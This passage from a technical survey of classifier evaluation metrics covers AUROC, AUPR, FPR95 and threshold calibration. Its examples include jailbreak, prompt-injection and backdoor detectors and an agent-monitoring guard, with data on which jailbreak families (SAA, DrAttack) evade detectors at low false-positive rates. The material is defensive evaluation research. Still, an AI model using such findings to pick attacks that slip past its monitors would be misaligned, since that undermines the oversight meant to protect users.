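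Unlike AUROC, AUPR has no fixed chance level. A random order has a precision close to the prevalence at every recall, so its AUPR is also about equal to the prevalence. *CODE-II* (2025), which presents a dataset of heart recordings, therefore divides AUPR by prevalence. An AUPR of 0.60 is twelve times the chance level for a diagnosis with 5% prevalence, but only 1.2 times for one with 50% prevalence. The ratio's maximum also depends on prevalence, and is only 2 when prevalence is 50%. In the six-prompt example, a hundred copies of each benign prompt would lower average precision from 0.756 to 0.345, although the order of the prompts would be the same.

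AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the scores are reversed too, because the pairs remain the same. Papers on OOD detection therefore often report both AUPR-out, with OOD inputs as positives, and AUPR-in, with ID inputs as positives. If the test set for the detector of A, B and C has nine ID inputs for every OOD input, average precision is 0.27 with OOD inputs as positives and 0.96 with ID inputs as positives. The chance levels are 0.10 and 0.90, so a reader who saw only the 0.96 might wrongly think the detector nearly perfect. The ratio of ID to OOD inputs in a benchmark usually reflects the sizes of the chosen datasets rather than how often unfamiliar inputs occur in use, so AUPR values from OOD sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

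### The dispute over rare positives

Many researchers consider AUPR a better measure than AUROC when positives are rare. The usual reason, given in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026), is that when there are very many negatives, even a lot of false positives raise the false positive rate only slightly, and so barely lower AUROC.

Saito and Rehmsmeier made the best-known case for this view with simulated classifiers. Two of the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.80, but one ranked better near the top of the list and the other near the bottom. The table shows results for these two classifiers' score distributions with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives.

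| | Better near the top | Better near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positives at a recall of 0.20 | 16 | 543 |
| False positives at a recall of 0.50 | 625 | 1,591 |
| False positives at a recall of 0.95 | 8,145 | 5,271 |
| AUPR | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The first classifier is clearly better for someone who can follow up only a few hundred cases, but AUROC does not show this. The second is better for someone who must find 95% of the positives, even though its AUPR is lower.

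The two measures can also rank classifiers differently on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested programs that search a worm's genome for a certain kind of gene, using 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, at 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had the higher AUPR, at 0.106 compared with 0.054.

Researchers still commonly prefer AUPR. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for this preference, and its test data include credit card transactions, 0.17% of which are fraudulent. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for similar reasons, but also rejects AUPR. In its setting, the operator limits the share of false alarms among flagged cases and wants the highest recall within that limit, whereas AUPR starts from a level of recall and measures the false alarms at that level.

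McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to prefer AUPR. They write both measures as averages over the positives. Let t be the score of a random positive, E the average over all such scores, F(t) the share of all inputs that score above t, and π the prevalence. Then:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

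The first line follows from counting pairs, because FPR(t) is the share of negatives that score higher than a positive with score t. The second follows because AUPR is the average precision at the positives' scores, and precision is 1 minus the share of flagged inputs that are negative. By Bayes' rule, that share is (1 − π) × FPR(t) / F(t). The two lines therefore differ only in the constant 1 − π and the division by F(t). Because F(t) is small when t is high, false positives with high scores count for more in AUPR.

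The effect appears in the six prompts, where the filter ranks a benign prompt (0.80) directly above a harmful one (0.60), and another benign prompt (0.45) directly above another harmful one (0.30). Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.667 to 0.778. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.756 to 0.867, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.806.

McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a mistake higher in the list always raises AUPR more than correcting a lower one. This is slightly too strong. In a list with five benign prompts at the top, then four harmful ones, one benign and one harmful, correcting the upper mistake adds 0.007 to average precision and correcting the lower one adds 0.009. The rule holds if precision never rises down the list, as with the best possible ROC curve.

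McDermott and colleagues also slightly overstate their conclusion that class imbalance is not what separates the two measures, because F(t) depends on prevalence. At a threshold with a recall of 0.10 and a false positive rate of 0.001, the weight 1 / F(t) is about 20 if half of the inputs are positive and about 500 if 1% are. AUPR therefore gives more weight to the top of the list when positives are rare. Whether that is desirable still depends on the use, as they argue.

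The same weighting can favour groups with more positives. If a model's scores are calibrated for a group in which positives are rare, few of its members can have high scores. At a prevalence of 0.1%, for example, at most 0.2% of the group can score above 0.5. Most of the high scores then belong to the other group, as do the mistakes that affect AUPR most. McDermott and colleagues prove that as prevalence in the first group approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPR most almost certainly involves only members of the second. This limit is a rather extreme case, since a group with almost no positives has almost none to misrank, so the argument depends largely on their experiments.

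One simulation used two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly selected the best of several random reorderings of the scores. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while selecting by AUPR improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. However, with only 100 simulated people per group, the 1% group had about one positive.

They also trained many models on four real datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and deaths in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race. Where the groups had similar prevalences, the results were mixed. Where prevalences differed more, a high AUPR was more strongly associated than a high AUROC with an advantage for the higher-prevalence group. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the difference in prevalence. The experiments support the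 direction of the effect but don't establish its size when positives are very rare, because no group had a prevalence below 9% and the largest ratio of prevalences between groups was only about 2.8.

McDermott and colleagues also searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPR better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for this claim, and another 135 cited only works that do not make it. They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, when missed positives are a serious problem, or when groups must benefit equally. They recommend AUPR when false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive drug trials.

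*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), which gives guidance for medical imaging, recommends AUROC as the default because it is easy to interpret and independent of prevalence. It adds that average precision can be more suitable under high class imbalance (the text has "balance", apparently a slip), because it takes precision into account. One of its examples has 10 true positives, 1 false negative, 100 false positives and 10,000 true negatives. Balanced accuracy is 0.95, as is the area under a ROC curve through that single point, but precision is only 0.09, so in a cancer screening programme more than nine in ten biopsies would be unnecessary.

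This is a good reason to look at precision before adopting a classifier, but a weaker reason to compare classifiers by AUPR, since all classifiers on the same test set face the same prevalence. The recommendations also rest on agreement among 73 experts, and Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another. McDermott and colleagues' derivation is firmer, but it shows only how each measure weights mistakes, and the right weighting depends on how far down the ranked list the operator will go.

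### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is a compromise that measures the area under only part of the ROC curve. Li lists it as one response to the common complaint that some regions of the curve correspond to no realistic use. If an operator would never accept a false positive rate above 0.10, dividing the area from 0 to 0.10 by 0.10 gives the average recall over that range. For the two simulated classifiers with an AUROC of 0.80, this average is 0.45 for the one that ranks better near the top and 0.18 for the other, while guessing gives 0.05. Partial AUROC thus shows a difference between the classifiers that full AUROC does not, and unlike AUPR, it does not change with prevalence.

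Its drawback is that someone has to choose the range, and the choice can change which classifier ranks higher. If the operator needs a recall of at least 0.90, only the top of the curve matters. There the average false positive rate is 0.82 for the first classifier and 0.55 for the second, so the second now ranks higher. Evaluators should therefore choose the range based on the application's needs before they see the curves.

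## False positive rate at fixed recall, and the choice of threshold

Partial AUROC averages a classifier's performance over a range of thresholds, but an operator has to pick a single threshold. Many evaluations therefore fix recall, usually at 95%, and report the false positive rate at that threshold, or fix the false positive rate, for example at 1%, and report recall.

Neither figure changes with prevalence, and both describe a threshold that someone might use. However, each is a single point on the ROC curve. A small test set may give a poor estimate of that point, and a threshold chosen on one kind of data may give a different recall and false positive rate on another.

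### FPR95 and the ODIN paper

Research on OOD detection mostly uses a measure called FPR95. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) popularized it in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced the ODIN detector. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, cite two papers from 2016 for the measure, so it predates ODIN.

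ODIN builds on a baseline that treats the classifier's highest class probability as a sign that an image is familiar. It divides the classifier's raw outputs by a large constant before converting them to probabilities, and it alters each image slightly in the direction that raises its score. The alteration can raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between the two groups' scores.

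Liang and colleagues count ID inputs as positives. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If S is a score that rises with unfamiliarity, as in the version given by Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, then:

τ = the 95th percentile of S among ID inputs

FPR95 = P(S ≤ τ | OOD)

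A lower FPR95 is better, and a detector that guesses at random scores 95%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against cropped images from another dataset, ODIN reduced FPR95 from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. With a different network and resized images, FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 25.5%, but AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%, and AUPR with ID inputs as positives fell slightly.

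FPR95 can also get worse when AUROC improves. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the baseline had a better AUROC against random noise than against resized photographs of scenes (81.8% compared with 70.6%), but a worse FPR95 (95.4% compared with 83.3%). It scored most of the noise as more anomalous than most of the familiar images, but still accepted nearly all of the noise at the threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images.

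ODIN's results are somewhat too favourable, because Liang and colleagues chose its settings to minimise FPR95 on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset. They report that the choice of tuning dataset appears not to matter. Zhang and colleagues think this practice produces overoptimistic results, and their benchmark tunes detectors on OOD classes that do not appear in the test set.

### Two conventions under one name

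Other papers use "false positive rate at 95% recall" for a different quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives, so their measure is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector correctly flags 95% of OOD inputs. The two versions measure opposite errors at different thresholds.

The difference can be large. Suppose two detectors both produce normally distributed scores for ID inputs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their scores for OOD inputs are also normally distributed, but with different means and standard deviations.

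| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| OOD scores: mean and standard deviation | 2 and 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted | 43% | 61% |
| ID inputs flagged when 95% of OOD inputs are caught | 90% | 25% |

With a threshold of 1.645, detector A accepts 95% of ID inputs but also 43% of OOD inputs. To detect 95% of OOD inputs, the threshold must drop to −1.29, which wrongly rejects 90% of ID inputs. A is therefore the better of the two detectors under ODIN's convention, which fixes recall on ID inputs, but much the worse when recall is fixed on OOD inputs instead.

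Published FPR95 figures can look comparable when they measure different errors. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 34.9% for the baseline on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 34.7% that Liang and colleagues report for one OOD dataset. The first figure is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as OOD, while the second is the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted.

Papers and software still differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positives when computing FPR95. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows ODIN in treating ID inputs as positives, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) treats OOD inputs as positives. The library pytorch-ood cites the ODIN paper for FPR95, but its *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* treats OOD inputs as positives. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, does the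 same. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), describes ID inputs as positives, but Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD inputs in version 1.5.

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, combines the two descriptions. It calls OOD inputs positive, then defines its measure as the false positive rate when the detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly. Taken literally, this definition always gives 5%, because the false positives are the 5% of ID data that the detector misclassifies. The intended measure is presumably ODIN's.

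ODIN's version is equivalent to recall at a fixed false positive rate. If OOD inputs are the positive class, accepting 95% of ID inputs means a false positive rate of 5%, and the share of OOD inputs accepted is 1 minus recall. Detector A's FPR95 of 43% is therefore equivalent to a recall of 57% at a 5% false positive rate. From here on, FPR95 means ODIN's version.

Papers could avoid the ambiguity by naming both groups. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses the clumsy but clear notation FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD means inputs with a semantic shift.

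### Thresholds that depend on the OOD data

ODIN's convention is more practical because an operator usually has plenty of in-distribution inputs and can set a threshold that accepts 95% of them without knowing what OOD inputs will appear. The reverse convention requires a sample of OOD inputs to set the threshold, so a benchmark with several OOD datasets uses a separate threshold for each. A deployed detector cannot do this because the source dataset of each input is unknown.

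Suppose detector A is also tested on an easier OOD dataset, whose scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Catching 95% of this dataset requires a threshold of 2.36, which flags 0.9% of ID inputs. The harder dataset still requires −1.29, which flags 90%. A benchmark might report the average, 46%, but no single threshold produces both rates. At 2.36, the detector misses 57% of the harder dataset. *OOD-RL-Bench* sets its thresholds from the anomalies' scores, so its false positive rates show how often a detector flags ID inputs at a given recall, not how often an operator could expect it to do so at one fixed threshold.

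FPR95 describes a detector at a single threshold, which may suit no application. *What Information Matters?* lists it among the threshold-independent metrics, but it is independent only in the sense that nobody has to choose the threshold by hand. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak point out that in OpenOOD results, thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar inputs also accept between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar ones. They argue that controlling the rate of accepted unfamiliar inputs is essential in a medical system. In simulated networks tested by Cai and colleagues, one detector had an AUROC of 61.1% for unfamiliar classes and accepted 91.6% of them, barely better than guessing.

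### Recall at a low false positive rate

The number of false alarms that is acceptable usually limits the choice of threshold for a harm filter. If a chatbot receives a million harmless messages a day, its filter would block 50,000 of them at a false positive rate of 5% and 10,000 at 1%. AUROC is a poor guide to recall at such rates, because most of the area under the curve comes from higher false positive rates.

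The table compares two invented filters whose scores are normally distributed for each type of prompt. For benign prompts, both filters' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For harmful prompts, the first filter's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second's have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

| | Harmful scores spread out | Harmful scores bunched together |
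|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.937 |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 14% | 0% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 37% | 0.8% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 64% | 44% |
| Recall at 10% FPR | 76% | 86% |

The bunched filter has the higher AUROC but catches almost no harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. It gives nearly all harmful prompts a score between 1 and 2.2, which is above the scores of most benign prompts but below 2.33, the threshold that only 1% of benign prompts exceed. Fixing recall at 95% would not reveal this problem either, because at that recall the bunched filter flags 13% of benign prompts and the other filter flags 36%.

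Researchers who study privacy attacks have changed their practice for this reason. A membership inference attack aims to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for reporting recall at false positive rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which enlarge the region near zero. One established attack identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Earlier papers had reported results equivalent to false positive rates between 3% and 40%.

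*PSA*, a forum post addressed to alignment researchers, also recommends reporting recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% for classifiers that detect misbehaviour by AI models. It argues that an attack that confidently exposes one person in a thousand and guesses about the rest is a serious threat, while one that does slightly better than chance on everybody is not, even if both have the same AUROC. The post concerns classifiers with AUROCs of about 99%, where the metric hardly distinguishes one from another.

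*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found a similar gap in detectors of prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. Several detectors had high AUROC and AUPR but low recall under strict limits on false positives. The paper attributes this to poorly calibrated probabilities and suggests that temperature scaling, a standard correction, might help. That seems unlikely for a detector with two classes, because temperature scaling divides every input's raw score by the same constant. The ranking stays the same, so the recall at any given false positive rate does too. Temperature scaling can help a detector that uses a fixed probability cut-off, but not one whose threshold is set by counting false alarms.

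### How precisely a test set can measure rare errors

An estimate of a low false positive rate depends on very few false alarms. If a filter flags 5 of 500 benign prompts, the measured rate is 1%, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. For the filter with spread-out scores, recall would be about 23% at the low end of that range and 50% at the high end. Five hundred prompts are too few to measure a rate of 0.1%, because a single false alarm gives 0.2%. Ten false alarms in 10,000 prompts give a measured rate of 0.1%, with an interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%.

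The same uncertainty affects any threshold set from a sample. The data used to set it are the calibration set, and the false positive rate that the threshold then produces on new data is the realised FPR. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply a known result about how far the two can differ by chance. Suppose the calibration set has n benign inputs and the target rate is α. Let ℓ be (n + 1)α rounded down, and put the threshold at the ℓ-th highest calibration score. If new inputs come from the same distribution and no scores tie, the realised FPR follows a Beta distribution:

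realised FPR ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

The table gives the range that contains the realised FPR for 95% of calibration sets.

| Calibration inputs | Target of 5% | Target of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.4% to 8.4% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on about 530,000 spare photographs of house numbers. They divided the photographs into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% FPR, and measured the actual FPR on the remaining photographs. The 53 results closely matched the predicted distribution.

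An operator who must keep the false positive rate within a limit can set a more cautious threshold. With 200 calibration inputs, setting the threshold at the tenth highest score gives an average false positive rate of about 5%, but the actual rate exceeds 5% almost half the time. Moving the threshold to the fifth highest score reduces that chance to about 3% and the average rate to 2.5%, but also lowers recall. Even with the threshold at the highest calibration score, ensuring a rate below 1% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 inputs, and ensuring a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995.

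Novello and colleagues propose a related correction for published results. It replaces the measured false positive rates with cautious estimates that hold at every threshold at once, with a chosen probability. The correction is suited to certifying safety-critical detectors, where an optimistic estimate does more harm than an imprecise one. All these guarantees assume that the calibration data resemble the data in use.

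### When the calibration data are the wrong kind

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guard that monitors AI agents by measuring text similarity. The calibration rule produced no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.9%. On 192 new legitimate replies per model, with different request templates and source formats, the guard flagged 7.8% of Luna's and 35.9% of Sol's. The stricter threshold therefore didn't keep false positives low, and it also reduced Luna's true positives from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. Since templates and formats changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

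In other cases a new threshold is enough. *SpecGuard* (2026) presents a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a language model's behaviour. The detector tracks an acceptance rate that drops when a trigger is present. On clean inputs the average rate ranged from about 0.68 for summaries of news articles to 0.83 for mathematics problems, so a threshold set on one kind of work could be badly wrong for another. With a trigger, the average rate was far below the clean rates for all four kinds of work tested. The paper concludes that operators should recalibrate on representative traffic rather than train a new detector for each use.

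Recalibration can thus restore the intended false positive rate, but it preserves recall only if the positives still score well clear of the negatives.

### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

The most thorough recent test of this problem concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that examine a model's internal workings, each on four openly available chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks.

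The main detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 harmful and harmless reference prompts. GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change in response to it, with those of safe and unsafe examples. HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signs of refusal. The fourth detector is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The fifth, a baseline, uses only the text and measures its perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the words lower probability.

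Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the actual FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
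| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that, with a calibration set this small, a threshold that transfers properly could give a false positive rate of up to about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 rates exceed that limit, so chance does not explain these results. The rate also exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 cases on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the false positive rate was lower than with Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. One cause is that MTK and the probe use Dolly prompts among their harmless references, so they score Dolly prompts lower than real users' prompts, which makes the threshold too low.

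Calibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's realised FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered recall. MTK's average recall over the twelve families fell from 0.965 to 0.570 on Llama 2, and GradSafe's fell from 0.754 to 0.350 on Mistral. Much of the high recall under the curated threshold had therefore come from flagging a large share of ordinary users.

The averages also hide families that the detectors miss almost entirely. For one family, SAA, MTK on Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.918 but a recall of only 0.002 at the realised FPR of 3.2%. If both groups of scores had been normal with equal spread, that AUROC would imply a recall of about 0.55 at the same FPR. The scores instead resemble those of the invented filter whose harmful prompts bunch just below the threshold. The original SAA data all share one underlying request, so the researchers repeated the test with 850 different requests,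 and recall was still only 0.007.

MTK's failure on the same family is less certain on Llama 2. Recall was 0.114 at a realised FPR of 5.4%, but 1.000 at 7.6%. With 500 benign test prompts, those rates differ by 11 false alarms, and sampling error alone means a measured 5.4% could reflect a true FPR of roughly 4% to 8%. A single recall figure means little where the curve is this steep, which is a good reason to also publish the curve around the chosen threshold.

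Other attack families besides SAA also had low recall despite a high AUROC. Of the 16 combinations of four internal detectors and four models, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a recall below 0.20. Nine still had one when SAA was excluded. DrAttack, the technique for which Ahmed and colleagues had to lower their filter's threshold, had an AUROC of 0.928 and a recall of 0.124 with MTK on Mistral.

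Results were worse with a 1% limit on false positives. No internal detector had an average recall above 0.416. The table shows averages over the twelve families on Llama 3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% target | Recall at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 0.174 | 0.742 |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 0.200 | 0.646 |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 0.416 | 0.683 |
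| Perplexity | 0.595 | 0.160 | 0.233 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 0.012 | 0.085 |

MTK has the highest AUROC and the highest recall at the 5% target, but at 1% the linear probe's recall is more than twice MTK's. Perplexity's AUROC is not far above chance, but its recall at 1% is close to MTK's, and on Llama 2 it is higher (0.171 compared with 0.125). Perplexity detects a few families very well and others hardly at all. For example, it catches every SAA prompt on three of the four models. An operator might reasonably run it alongside an internal detector despite its low AUROC.

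Recall also depends on the choice of reference prompts. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's harmful references with SAA examples, recall for SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.002 to 1.000, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the same change reduced recall for SAA from 0.438 to 0.324 and average recall for the others from 0.472 to 0.095. Adding examples of a missed family and retesting only that family would not reveal the losses in the others.

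Tehabsim and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The two collections of real prompts do not represent every deployment, and software assigned the benign labels in WildChat. Some detectors are adaptations of the published versions, so the results are not a ranking of the methods. Recall here means recognising an attack prompt, not preventing harm. Of 40 model answers that an automated judge had classed as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm in a manual check. The tests exclude attackers who adapt to the detector, which probably inflates the recall figures. Families with as few as 19 prompts count as much in the averages as those with 500.

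### Thresholds that change with the random seed

MTK's published version fixes a random seed for each chat model, which determines the choice of reference prompts, among other things. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the evaluation with about fifty seeds. The published seed ranked first by average AUROC for three models and second for the fourth. The researchers draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds. On Mistral, redrawing only the reference prompts made recall for SAA vary from 0 to 1, although average AUROC stayed fairly stable.

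In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) found that the random seed can have a large effect through the threshold alone. The systems they examined represent network traffic as a graph of connections between machines and score each connection for signs of an attack. Two of them, Argus and Euler, set the threshold by scoring a random sample of data and taking a percentile of the scores. Changing the seed changes the sample, and therefore the threshold.

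Zhao and Hassan ran Euler and Argus with ten seeds on each of four datasets. Euler's recall on one dataset varied by 70.4 percentage points between the best and worst seeds. They also measured the share of attack campaigns in which a system flags at least one event, since a single alert may be enough to expose an intrusion. For Argus, this share varied by up to 42.1 points, with as many as 24 campaigns detected under some seeds and missed under others. Gaps between the best and worst seeds tend to grow as more seeds are tried, and two typical runs would differ by less. Still, a paper that reported only one run could have published almost any result within these ranges.

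A third system, Pikachu, chose its threshold using the test labels. Zhao and Hassan instead chose a threshold on the earlier half of the data and applied it to the later half. On one dataset, this reduced the share of campaigns detected from 59.6% to zero and lowered recall by 66.4 points. On another, recall did not change but the false positive rate rose by 34.7 points.

On a third dataset, precision fell by 54.5 points while recall and the false positive rate barely changed. Since precision depends only on those two rates and prevalence, either attacks were rarer in the later half or a slight rise in the false positive rate added enough false alerts to outnumber the few true ones. The two procedures also test on different periods, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the threshold.

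Zhao and Hassan recommend using a deterministic rule to set the threshold on a stated set of data from before the test period. They acknowledge that this makes results reproducible but does not ensure that the threshold transfers. In one of their datasets, 12.5% of the connections in the validation period are malicious, compared with 0.6% in the test period.

### Measuring sensitivity to the threshold

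Thresholds drift less harmfully if there is a wide gap between the scores of the two classes. AUROC and FPR95 do not measure this gap, because they depend only on the order of the scores. A measure called AUTC, which dates from 2023, attempts to do so. As pytorch-ood implements it, the computation rescales all scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then plots the false positive rate and the false negative rate against the threshold. The false negative rate is 1 minus recall, with OOD inputs as positives. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves:

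AUTC = (area under FPR + area under FNR) / 2

Lower is better. The formula has a simpler equivalent. An ID input with a score of s is a false alarm at every threshold below s, so it adds s to the first area before averaging over inputs. An OOD input with a score of s is a miss at every threshold above s, so it adds 1 − s to the second. Therefore:

AUTC = (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score) / 2

Consider two detectors that each score five ID and five OOD inputs:

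| | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Narrow gap | 0, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, 0.48 | 0.52, 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 1 | 1 | 0.36 |

Both detectors rank the inputs perfectly and have an FPR95 of zero. The first makes no errors at any threshold between 0.15 and 0.85, while the second makes none only between 0.48 and 0.52. If scores rose by 0.15 in use, as they might with a new kind of traffic, the first detector would still make no errors at a threshold of 0.5, but the second would flag four of its five familiar inputs.

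AUTC also has serious weaknesses. Because it depends only on the two means, it can rank a detector above another that makes fewer mistakes. If a detector gives 90% of ID inputs a score of 0, and gives the other 10% and all OOD inputs a score of 1, its AUTC is 0.05. This is better than the AUTC of either detector in the table, although no threshold can separate that 10% of ID inputs from the OOD inputs.

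The rescaling also makes AUTC sensitive to a single extreme score. If the wide-gap detector gave an additional OOD input a score of 10, rescaling would compress all the other scores into the bottom tenth of the range. Its AUTC would rise from 0.08 to 0.38, worse than the narrow-gap detector's, even though the same raw threshold would still produce the same decisions on the original ten inputs. Changing the form of the score can also change AUTC. Reflex-Guard's total z and its probability would generally have different AUTCs, even though they have the same AUROC.

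## What an out-of-distribution test set contains

Computing an OOD detector's AUROC or FPR95 always requires two datasets, one to represent familiar inputs and one to represent unfamiliar inputs. Replacing either dataset changes the score and often changes how detectors rank. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the pairs used in more than a hundred recent conference papers and found no consistent pattern, so many published scores are hard to compare.

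### How OpenOOD builds its sets

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues pair each in-distribution dataset with fixed near-OOD and far-OOD test sets. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain small photographs of other objects. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images that overlapped with CIFAR classes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images, and NINCO, with 5,879. The far-OOD sets are plants from the iNaturalist website, textures, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O. The benchmark omits two sets from the ODIN paper because obvious artifacts in their images make them trivial to detect.

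The main results average AUROC over the datasets in each group. The table shows three detectors. The baseline uses the classifier's highest class probability, and KNN uses the distance from an input's embedding to its nearest neighbours in the training data. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer of the network before computing a score.

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
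|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Of the three methods, KNN is the best on CIFAR-10 and ASH is the worst, but ASH is the best on ImageNet. KNN beats the baseline on ImageNet's far-OOD sets but does worse than it on the near-OOD sets, so an average over both groups would hide this difference.

Group averages also hide differences between datasets. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier. For each dataset, they reported the lowest FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. In the far-OOD group, this ranged from 1.2% on plants to 21.2% on textures. It was 16.9% on NINCO, a near-OOD set, so the far-OOD textures were harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues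 had sorted the ImageNet sets by how difficult they were for earlier detectors, and that order may not hold for a newer network.

OpenOOD v1.5 also has a test that adds three covariate-shifted sets to the in-distribution images: 10,000 images with artificial corruptions such as blur, a set with changes of style, and a set of newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes. Flagging a blurry photograph of a dog as out-of-distribution therefore lowers a detector's score. With these sets added, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points, and the baseline's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

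Whether the blurry dog should count as OOD depends on what the detector is for. Zhang and colleagues think it should not, and add that rejecting it wastes a classifier's ability to generalise. But the classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on the original familiar images and 54.4% on the enlarged set, so it gets many of the added images wrong. An operator who mainly wants warning of likely errors might want those images flagged.

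### Familiar objects in unfamiliar sets

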